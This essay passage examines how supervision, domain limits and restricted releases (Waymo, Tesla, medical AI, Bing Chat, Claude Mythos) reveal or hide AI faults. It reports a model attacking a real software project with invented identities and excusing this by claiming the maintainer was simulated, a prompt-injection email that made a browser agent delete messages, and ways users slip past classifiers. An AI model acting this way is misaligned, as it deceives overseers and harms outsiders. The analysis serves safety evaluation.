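Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced the removal of the monitors in January 2026, but tracking data first suggested that the whole Austin fleet was running without them in August, according to a Chinese technology report, IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, is also cautious about whether the change was complete.

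If monitors are removed gradually, and cars with and without them drive the same streets, the difference in crash rates shows how many crashes the monitors were preventing. To make that comparison, outsiders would need separate crash and mileage figures for each group.

Human control has also moved from inside the car to remote operators. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four new crash reports that Tesla filed with the federal safety regulator, one of them classed as a collision involving a remote operator. An operator who can take control remotely can prevent a crash or cause one, so a crash rate that includes such help does not measure the software alone.

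In November, the commentator Motorhead (2026) concluded from newer federal data that Tesla's robotaxi crashes were growing faster than its mileage. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* also counts five interventions by remote operators. One would expect a worsening record if the monitors had been hiding failures, but harder routes or chance could equally explain it, so it is weak evidence about the monitors.

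In September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The service is open to the public in limited areas of Austin (Stanciuc, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*, 2026). A day after the launch, federal regulators were investigating whether the car complied with safety rules (NOTUS, *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis*, 2026). American manufacturers certify their own cars, so the investigation could begin after the Cybercab was already carrying passengers.

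The missing controls also limit what a regulator can do after a failure. California's new rules allow the state to order a company to put a test driver or support staff back in its cars, but a test driver couldn't drive a Cybercab because it has no manual controls.

### Doctors who check the software

A safety driver is meant to leave eventually, but a doctor who checks an AI model's output usually stays after the trial ends. A failure that the supervisor masks matters less if the supervisor remains. In medicine, it matters more whether the doctor and the software together do better than the doctor alone.

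Suppose that out of 1,000 broken bones, doctors working alone would miss 30 and the software alone would miss 100. If doctors who check the software catch 90 of its 100 misses, together they miss only ten. A trial of doctors using the software would correctly show that it helps, but not how dangerous it would be for a hospital to save money by using the software alone.

That benefit depends on the doctors judging independently. If the software's result sways them and they catch only 60 of its 100 misses, the pair will miss 40 broken bones, more than the doctors would miss alone. In this example, the software does harm if doctors catch fewer than 70% of its misses.

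Doctors can be swayed by wrong suggestions. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience did worse when the suggestion was wrong, and the least experienced were affected most. A laboratory test may exaggerate the effect, since no patient's life depends on the answer. But the researchers know which suggestions are wrong, so they can measure an effect that is hidden in ordinary practice.

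A large Swedish trial called MASAI had a much more encouraging result. It compared standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with a system in which software scored each image for risk. One radiologist read most of the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Among more than 100,000 women, the radiologists with AI support found more cancers and did far less reading. The latest results, from 2026, also showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings, which suggests that finding more cancers did not mean missing other dangerous tumours.

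The two results are compatible. A wrong suggestion can mislead a radiologist, but if the software is right often enough and directs attention to the right images, its help can outweigh that harm. MASAI supports using the software while a person still reads the images, but it does not show how well the software would do alone.

Researchers could learn more from such trials by recording the software's errors separately from harm to patients. Kale's *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* sets out a plan to review both across randomised trials. Preliminary searches found that many trials did not mention harmful events. The plan also highlights "inhuman errors", such as missing a badly displaced fracture that any doctor would notice. Supervising doctors will catch almost all of these errors, so they will seldom harm a patient during a trial, but they are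 also the most likely to cause harm if the doctor stops looking.

### Approving an agent's requests

Many AI agents ask the user's permission before they run a program, change a file or send a message, so the user supervises them one action at a time. The agent waits for an answer, which gives the user more time to decide than a safety driver has, but the user may have to answer dozens of requests an hour.

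Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. A careful user will refuse one request every ten days and approve the other 99.9%. A user who clicks "yes" without reading will approve them all. Their approval rates are almost identical, but the second user provides no protection. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show that people have stopped paying attention, just as a low number of disengagements doesn't show that a car is safe.

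Refusals are equally hard to interpret. A user may refuse a command because it is dangerous, or because it is slow, unnecessary or no longer wanted. A developer could sort refusals as engineers sort a safety driver's interventions, by running the refused command on an isolated copy of the user's files to see what it would have done. Without that step, the developer learns very little from a refusal, even though it protects the user.

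Asking the user only about risky actions would reduce the burden, but software would then have to decide which actions are risky, and the user would never see any it wrongly judged safe. Claude Mythos 5 justified its attack on a real software project in the British test by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. An agent that reasoned this way about its own permissions could classify a harmful action as harmless and go ahead. Fixed rules or a separate system should therefore decide when to ask, at least for actions that affect outsiders or can't be undone.

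Even a user who reads every request may not understand it. A request to install a package looks routine, but the harmful part may be several files deep. In this respect the user is worse off than a safety driver, who can at least see the pedestrian.

### When people do catch the error

Supervision has prevented a lot of harm. Delphi's drivers took control 178 times in about 3,000 miles, and some of the errors they corrected could have caused a crash. In the British incident, the project's maintainer refused the malicious code even though the agent had invented several people to argue for it. Unlike Uber's operator, the maintainer had a single proposal to judge, didn't have to decide within seconds, and had good reason to be suspicious of strangers.

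Some of these advantages can be built into a test. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. A camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also cut its top speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. At 25, a car needs about a third of the stopping distance it needs at 44, so a slow reaction is less likely to be fatal.

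Other changes made the car less dependent on the driver. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay from its own software. It reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the updated software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber had improved the software with that crash in mind, so the simulation is good evidence that it fixed the known fault but weaker evidence about other faults.

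None of these measures shows how many errors a supervisor would catch. A developer can estimate that by planting some. Airports do this with baggage screeners by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans. An AI company could occasionally ask users to approve an action that looks harmful but does nothing, and a hospital could add past scans with readings known to be wrong to a radiologist's list, as long as no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Planting errors on a public road is too dangerous. A company can test safety drivers on a closed course instead, but they will expect something to go wrong there.

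## Restricting where and on what the system runs

A developer can keep a system out of situations where it is likely to make mistakes, in addition to having a supervisor catch mistakes as they happen. In California, for example, Waymo does not let its cars drive without a human driver when snow or ice covers the roads.

This kind of restriction usually stays in place after testing, since regulators approve a finished product only for its operational domain. It protects people well as long as the boundary is in the right place and the system stays inside it. But even a very long record inside the boundary gives little or no evidence of how the system would perform outside it.

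### How developers draw a domain

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes where the company's cars may operate in California. The domain includes freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at any speed limit and any hour. The cars may drive themselves in rain and fog, but not in snow or ice. The main remaining limit is geographical, and a map shows the permitted areas.

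Waymo can restrict some or all of its cars to part of the approved domain, for example by keeping them off certain roads in bad weather. The approved domain already included freeways in March 2025, eight months before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public.

Medical regulators set similar limits through a device's *indications for use*, which name the condition, the patients and often the equipment. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with the eye disease, and it specified one model of camera. American doctors may generally use a device outside its indications, so keeping within these limits depends on the doctor as well as the software.

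The developer of a language model can restrict topics, for example by blocking requests for help with making a virus more infectious. The developer can also disable tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs.

Some of these boundaries are easier to enforce than others. A car can stay inside a mapped area as long as it knows its position, and a model without email access can't send emails, however badly it reasons. But a car barred from icy roads has to recognise ice, and a topic filter has to recognise a dangerous question in innocent wording. A boundary that relies on recognition can fail at the same time as the system it is meant to restrain, because both may misinterpret the same input.

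### Moving into a new area

Suppose a self-driving car fails once per million miles in the area where its developer has tested it. The next area is 99% similar, but 1% of the driving there involves a condition that the first area lacked, and in that condition the car fails once every 1,000 miles. The number of failures per million miles in the new area will be

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 11

The car is 11 times as likely to fail in a second area that looks almost the same as the first. Driving another billion miles in the first area would give a more precise measure of its failure rate there, but no information about the new condition.

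More generally, the overall failure rate is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where each w is the share of use that takes place under one set of conditions, and each r is the failure rate under those conditions. Restricting the domain sets some of the w's to zero. The test will then give the same result whether the matching r's are tiny or enormous.

How much this matters depends on how different the new area is. Waymo describes its technology as "highly transferable to new environments", and says it validates the technology thoroughly before removing the driver in a new area. Its clean record on serious injuries in Los Angeles, where it expanded after San Francisco, supports the claim that the technology transfers. Most of what is on a Los Angeles street, such as junctions, cyclists and parked trucks, is also found in San Francisco.

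Expanding to a new type of road is a bigger change than expanding to a new city. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so even the cars' excellent record on city streets couldn't show whether they were ready for freeways.

In December 2022, Waymo's approved domain in California covered San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County, according to Huneycutt. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and more parts of northern and southern California that November.

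San Diego's transit agency objected when Waymo asked the Public Utilities Commission to approve its passenger safety plan for the last of these expansions. The agency feared that stalled cars would block buses and trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets during San Francisco's power cut. The commission's staff rejected the protest because they could consider only the passenger plan, and the DMV is responsible for road safety. Waymo's cars had already encountered tram tracks in San Francisco. Still, a local transit agency probably knows better than anyone which crossings would be worst to block, and the commission's staff could not consider that knowledge in their review.

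### Reaching the edge

A car that meets conditions outside its limits is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. In a Waymo car with a safety driver, the software also alerts the driver, who can take over and continue the trip. Without a safety driver, the car has to handle the problem itself or with advice from remote staff, and on a freeway even stopping can be dangerous.

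On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Waymo reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, that the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and kept going (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The car had detected a limit on where it could drive but did not respond properly.

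Other Waymo faults follow the same pattern. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers an earlier recall of cars that stopped for school buses but set off again too soon. The cars in all three cases would pass a test that checks only whether a car detects a hazard.

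On the day of the flood, Waymo restricted its fleet by changing its maps and adding weather controls to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later it decided to recall all 3,791 cars that could operate without a driver. Waymo owns all the cars and had already applied the restriction, so none had to be taken to a garage. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim remedy and reminded Waymo that it still had to provide a final one.

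The biggest advantage of this remedy was that Waymo could protect people within hours, before its engineers had worked out how the car should respond to deep water. But the remedy depends on weather forecasts and on knowing which roads flood, so a car could still come upon a flooded lane if a water main burst on a sunny day.

Because the restriction keeps cars away from floods, it also prevents their driving from providing evidence of whether new software handles floods better. A year without another incident would be evidence that the restriction works, but not that the software has improved. Before lifting the restriction, Waymo would need to test the software some other way, such as on a flooded closed course, so that its first proper test isn't in the next storm.

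### Waymo on the freeways

In November 2025 Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. It had previously carried employees and guests on freeways, and it cited millions of miles of freeway driving as preparation (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). About five months later, its cars began driving into roadworks.

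| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed roads or lanes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it improves its handling of closures |
| May 18 | Seven in the Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, recalls 3,871 cars and starts to resume on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight | Waymo updates its software on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three | California bans driverless freeway operation on November 11, and Waymo files another recall on November 19 |

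The spring entries had different causes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix the cars failed to recognise signs closing the ramps and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area they drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In some cases the software may not have recognised the roadworks. In others it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, so the car could enter a closed lane.

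Waymo's June update made its cars better at recognising roadworks, made them slow down if they might already be in roadworks, and gave roadworks higher priority over other hazards. The company also made better use of information about planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. The combination was sensible because a list of planned closures can keep a car away from cones that its software would misread, but it won't include an emergency closure after a crash or a crew that starts work early.

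The problem remained in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the November recall filing, 26E086, on an update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days after that update, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

California's DMV based its ban on two incidents. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day a car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The eight entries in the recall filing presumably include the three near Burlingame. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents followed corrective measures in the spring, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public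 Safety’*.

Reports differ on the size of the November recall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, including both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that gave 3,871. The press report probably repeated the figure from the June recall, which was also 3,871 and covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway trips.

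Waymo says that none of the autumn entries led to a collision or an injury, and it described the episodes as largely isolated. They may have been rare relative to the miles its cars drove, but people working in a closed lane depend on traffic staying out of it. Eleven entries without an injury are also weak evidence that an entry is safe, because even if the entries were independent, the true injury rate could be as high as about one in four.

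### What employee rides could have shown

Carrying employees before customers limits who is inside the car when something goes wrong. It does not protect road crews, because who is riding in the car doesn't affect whether it drives into a closed lane. Employees may report a frightening ride more reliably than customers would, but Waymo can find most such events in the car's records.

The stage could have revealed the fault if the cars had met enough closures. If they misread one closure in 100, a test with 30 closures would have a 74% chance of showing nothing wrong. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would need to meet about 300 independent closures without entering any before the company could be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than 1%.

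Total mileage doesn't measure how many closures the cars encountered. Road crews often work at night, when traffic is light. If employees mostly took freeway trips during the day, their cars could have covered millions of miles and encountered few closures. Several cars at one closure also provide less evidence than the same number at different closures, because they share software and detect the same cones. Five of the Phoenix entries took place on one day, and all seven in the Bay Area on another. If the cars in each group entered the same roadworks, the 13 spring entries may amount to only three or four independent failures.

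The public service ran for about five months before the first entry in Waymo's June filing. It probably involved more freeway driving than the employee stage, so even a few more months of employee rides might well not have revealed the fault. The fault may also have come from a later software update, in which case earlier driving could not have revealed it.

Waymo could have learned more by looking for closures. Road agencies announce many of them in advance, so the company could have sent cars to them with a specialist at the wheel. It could also have arranged cones in dozens of patterns on a closed course. Three hundred planned encounters with roadworks would be more useful for finding this fault than another million miles of ordinary freeway driving. Waymo may have done some of this, since it said its preparation included comprehensive testing.

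Anyone who had judged the repair in Waymo's June recall by its first three months would have been too confident. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and the entries in the November filing start on October 1, 98 days later. The filing lists 11 entries over 40 days. At that rate, the earlier period would have had about 27. If it really had none, luck is a very unlikely explanation, even allowing for several cars entering the same closure. By October, Waymo may have been driving more on freeways, meeting different kinds of roadworks, or using newer software.

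Waymo has taken its cars off freeways in every city where it offered freeway rides, although California's order applies only in that state. A ban on all freeways is crude, but the car can comply by following a map, without having to interpret traffic cones. The order covers Waymo's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

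If those specialists take over before a car enters a closed lane, they will hide the fault they are there to investigate, unless Waymo replays the drive without their steering. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. For roadworks, a count of closures the software handled on its own would be far better proof than a mileage total.

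### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. In Thailand, nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google developed a model that could give a result within minutes. In tests on stored images, it detected more than 90% of diseased eyes (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared more than 90% of healthy eyes (its specificity).

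Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed how nurses used the model in 11 Thai clinics, and reported their findings in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). The model was designed to reject any photograph too poor to assess, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, so the pictures came out dim or blurred. Slow internet connections also delayed the model's results.

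The model limited its own use by rejecting bad photographs. This was safe in a narrow sense, because a guess from a bad photograph could have missed a disease that leads to blindness. But patients with rejected images had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Nurses were frustrated when the model rejected pictures they thought were readable. Google later changed the procedure so that a specialist looked at rejected images before anyone told the patient to travel.

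A rough calculation shows how large this burden can be. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and the model rejects the images of 21% of them, sending 210 people to a specialist. Of the 790 whose images it accepts, suppose 750 are healthy and the model clears 95% of those. About 38 healthy people will get a false alarm. A study that measures accuracy only on acceptable images would leave out the rejections, even though they send more than five times as many people to a specialist as the false alarms do.

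Later studies were more encouraging about accuracy. In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported a trial of the model with more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai clinics, where it detected sight-threatening disease with 91% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Arthur Brant and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm*, checked a sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites in southern India where the software was already in routine use. Among the 3,941 patients whose photographs were good enough to grade, its sensitivity for severe disease was 97% and its specificity 96%. The other 13% had photographs outside the software's domain, so poor images were still a substantial problem years after the Thai study.

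This is good evidence that one well-developed model can keep its accuracy in new places, but other products have done worse. When Aaron Lee and colleagues tested seven eye-screening algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans in 2021, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. A hospital can't tell in advance how accurate a product will be on its own patients, so it should run a silent trial, as with Epic's sepsis model, even if the software has done well elsewhere.

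### Keeping a model away from a topic

A developer usually restricts topics by training the model to refuse certain requests and by adding a *classifier*, a separate program that reads the conversation and blocks it if the topic looks dangerous. It is often unclear what the classifier should block, because the same question about a software flaw can come from a criminal or from the engineer who has to repair it.

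Even an accurate classifier will block a lot of harmless use. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it will block 990 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones. The developer can make the classifier less strict, but more dangerous conversations will get through. A user can also get past the classifier by splitting a harmful project into smaller questions that each look innocent.

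Disabling a tool is more reliable than filtering its use. A model whose internet connection is really off can't attack a stranger's website, even if a user talks it into trying. But it also can't look up a train timetable, so developers tend to leave useful tools on and rely on filters.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different restrictions. Fable is for wider release and has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

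The restrictions make little or no difference on most subjects. In a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards took effect. For a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Anthropic reports only Mythos's score, 89.6%. Anthropic has to test the model without the restrictions to measure what it can do in a restricted area.

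Fable's behavior in use is still good evidence about many of Mythos's faults. If Fable invents the result of a calculation or deletes the wrong file during ordinary programming, Mythos will probably do the same, because they share an underlying model. This evidence transfers better than a self-driving car's record in one city transfers to another, because the streets differ even if the software is identical.

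There is much less evidence about the restricted topics. Suppose that people hold a billion conversations with Fable, that one in 1,000 includes a request for serious help with hacking, and that the safeguards stop 99% of those requests. The model then answers only 10,000 of the million requests. Those 10,000 are also an unusual sample, because the safeguards let them through. Many will be mild, and others will be dangerous requests in disguise. They can't show how the model would behave in the other 990,000. If the safeguards block a topic completely, there are no trials, and the rule of three gives no bound.

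Safeguards can also end a task before a failure develops. In the British test, a filter that stopped Mythos 5 at the first sign of an attack would have protected the software maintainer, but it would also have hidden the model's later use of fake identities. Releasing the model to a million more customers with the same filter would not have exposed that behavior.

An approved security team using Mythos can show how the model behaves during a long hacking task, but it has no reason to disguise its requests, so its work does not test whether Fable's safeguards can withstand determined attackers. Those safeguards are the only difference between the two versions, so anyone who gets past them has access to abilities close to those of Mythos.

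A developer could recover some of the missing evidence by replaying blocked requests. It would run the model without safeguards on a closed network and study the answers without sending them to the user. This could work well for single questions. A long hacking task would also need a realistic simulated network, and the model might detect the simulation. The developer would have to protect the results, since a successful replay could produce a working attack.

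## Restricting who may use it

Developers limit a system to selected users, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos, for at least three reasons. They may want to find faults before the public encounters them, give other people time to prepare for what the system can do, or keep a dangerous ability from anyone who would misuse it.

Each purpose calls for different users. To find faults, a developer needs users as varied as the public, including people who will try to break the system. To help others prepare for possible damage, it needs to include the people who run whatever the system could harm, such as banks or software companies. To limit misuse, it picks people it can identify and trust, but they are the least likely to show how a criminal would use the system.

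The users in a limited preview are usually fewer, more skilled and more cooperative than the public. Suppose one person in 1,000 would use a chatbot in a way that triggers a serious fault, and a company admits 500 people. If it picks them at random, there is a 39% chance that at least one will trigger the fault. If it admits only software engineers, and the fault appears when a frightened teenager asks for advice, the chance is close to zero, and admitting another 5,000 engineers would barely raise it.

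Skilled users can also make a fault look milder than it is. An engineer whose chatbot invents a programming command will probably notice within a minute, while a beginner may spend an afternoon on it. But the engineer will write a much better report.

### Bing Chat's long conversations

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot on February 7, 2023, to people it admitted from a waiting list. More than a million people joined the list in two days. Within about a week, users had published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. In a two-hour conversation, it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

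Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or draw it into a tone the company had not intended. It had expected people to search for information and had not fully foreseen that they would chat for entertainment. On February 17 it limited each conversation to five questions. By its count, only about 1% of conversations reached 50 messages. Ten thousand ordinary conversations would therefore include about 100 that long, but a tester who started a new conversation for every question would never see one.

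The preview revealed this fault quickly because Microsoft had admitted many people, some of whom were trying to provoke the chatbot. It was less effective at limiting harm, since those people received the threats. An earlier, smaller test may have given a warning. In November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sidney, and "Sydney" was Microsoft's code name for the Bing chatbot. One complaint is easy to overlook, but someone could have followed it up before Microsoft admitted so many people.

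Like Waymo's restriction on flood-prone roads, Microsoft's five-question limit also kept the company from seeing whether a repair worked. Microsoft raised the limit gradually over the following months.

### A browser agent and its attackers

Some faults appear only when somebody attacks the system. In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 paying customers a preview of Claude for Chrome, an agent that reads web pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms in the user's browser. Its main weakness was *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a page or an email. In one of Anthropic's tests, an email told the agent to delete the user's messages, claiming this was for security reasons, and the agent deleted them without asking.

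Before the preview, Anthropic tried 29 attack scenarios in 123 test cases. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. The protections included asking the user before risky actions and blocking the agent from financial websites. For four types of attack that exploit browser features, the success rate fell from 35.7% to zero, though this result covers only the types that Anthropic had thought of.

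A success rate of 11.2% would be alarming in a finished product. If an agent encountered ten such attacks with independent outcomes, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 70%. The preview limited harm well because it had only 1,000 users, few of whom were likely to encounter an attack.

Anthropic wanted the preview because its staff could not reproduce all the ways people browse or all the attacks they would meet. Restricting who could use the agent did not keep attackers out here, because attackers write the pages that users visit. But they had little reason to target an agent with only 1,000 users. Attacks become worthwhile once millions of people have the agent, so a preview without attacks would have been weak evidence of safety.

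In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a simulated attacker, which kept adapting its methods, succeeded about 1% of the time against a newer model. Around the same time, the company began offering the agent to more subscribers. The figures from the two tests are not strictly comparable, but an attacker that adapts is closer to a real criminal than a fixed list of attacks is.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

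The people running a medical pilot choose which clinics and staff take part, and often give them help that later users will not get. In early 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult. The tool used a language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a possible serious error. The clinician still made every decision.

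The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 of the visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

At first, having the tool made little difference to what clinicians did. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, both in the group that had the tool and in the comparison group, where the software ran unseen. Penda then began coaching the clinicians who had the tool. Colleagues showed them how to use it, and managers tracked unresolved warnings and praised good use. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20% in that group but hardly changed in the comparison group.

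The pilot therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. A clinic chain that only installed the software might get results closer to those of the first weeks. Penda found out what it takes to make such a tool useful, and anyone hoping to copy its result should budget for the coaching too.

The reviewers also judged care from clinicians' notes, so a tool that prompts fuller notes could make care look better than it is. When Penda contacted patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. PATH, a global health organisation, began a separate randomised trial with Penda to measure patients' outcomes.

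### Patients whom a trial leaves out

Trials select patients as well. In 2007 Harriette Van Spall and colleagues reviewed 283 randomised trials from leading medical journals. They found that 81% excluded people with certain common medical conditions and 39% excluded older people. They judged fewer than half of the exclusions to be strongly justified.

Restricting who may use a product can hide harms that appear once use widens, as happened with the heart drug spironolactone. A trial published in 1999 found that it cut deaths from severe heart failure by 30%. The drug can raise blood potassium enough to stop the heart, so the investigators excluded people with poor kidney function and regularly tested everyone else. Doctors in Ontario then began prescribing it widely, often to people much older than those in the trial. David Juurlink and colleagues found that among older heart-failure patients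 there, hospital admissions for high potassium rose from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11 per 1,000 in 2001.

Excluding frail patients protected them during the trial, but it also meant that the trial produced no evidence about them. Some of the later harm probably came from too little blood testing, which the trial had provided much as Penda provided coaching.

AI devices have similar gaps. When the FDA authorised the eye-screening software IDx-DR, it advised against using the software on pregnant patients, because diabetic eye disease can worsen rapidly during pregnancy. A clinic that screened them anyway could not rely on the software's trial results.

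### GPT-2 and the time to prepare

In February 2019 OpenAI restricted access to GPT-2, mainly to give others time. The model could continue a passage of text fluently, and OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published only the smallest of four versions at first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, it let researchers at several universities study the larger versions.

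In a report for OpenAI, Irene Solaiman and colleagues described tests at Cornell in which readers gave news stories written by the full GPT-2 model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version. They also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse of the versions it had already released.

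The Cornell result shows how one step can inform the next. If readers found the August version nearly as convincing as the last one, withholding the last one gave them very little protection.

OpenAI also learned that it did not control when the full model would become available. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. Restricting access to a model gives others time to prepare only until someone else builds an equivalent one.

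### Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced a similar choice in April 2026 with a far more capable model. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

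Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious *zero-day vulnerabilities*, flaws that a program's developers don't know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in a video program that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Willison (2026), an independent developer, acknowledged in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is excellent publicity, but thought the caution justified. He cited a test in which models tried to turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. He also quoted maintainers of widely used free software who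 said that AI-written bug reports used to be worthless, but that they had recently begun receiving many that identified real problems.

### What a head start is worth

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of release as a race between an attacker and a defender. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The researchers had a language model play a panel of five security experts and estimate how likely each step was to succeed in a given week, depending on which AI model the attacker or defender had.

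If a step has a chance κ of succeeding each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. When both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks

to be ready to attack, while the defender needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks

to release a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the chances of finding and exploiting the flaw drop to 0.22 and 0.14, and the attacker's average time rises to about 12 weeks. On average, the defender now releases the patch before the attack is ready.

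In the full model, the attacker can also study a patch to work out the flaw it repairs, and each week of delay has a cost to the AI company. The best head start was 24 weeks with two flaws and typically 12 weeks with one, so neither number should be taken as a recommendation. A more robust result is that some head start beat both immediate release and complete withholding. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, this held in 95% of runs that varied the panel's estimates.

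Under the model's assumptions, attackers get nothing better until the company releases its own system, but Mythos Preview had a rival on general sale within weeks. On April 30, 23 days after the launch, Willison (2026) noted that the UK AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

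Many of Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks before the launch, and OpenAI's safeguards may have slowed attackers who tried to use GPT-5.5. The head start was therefore longer than 23 days but probably much shorter than 168.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

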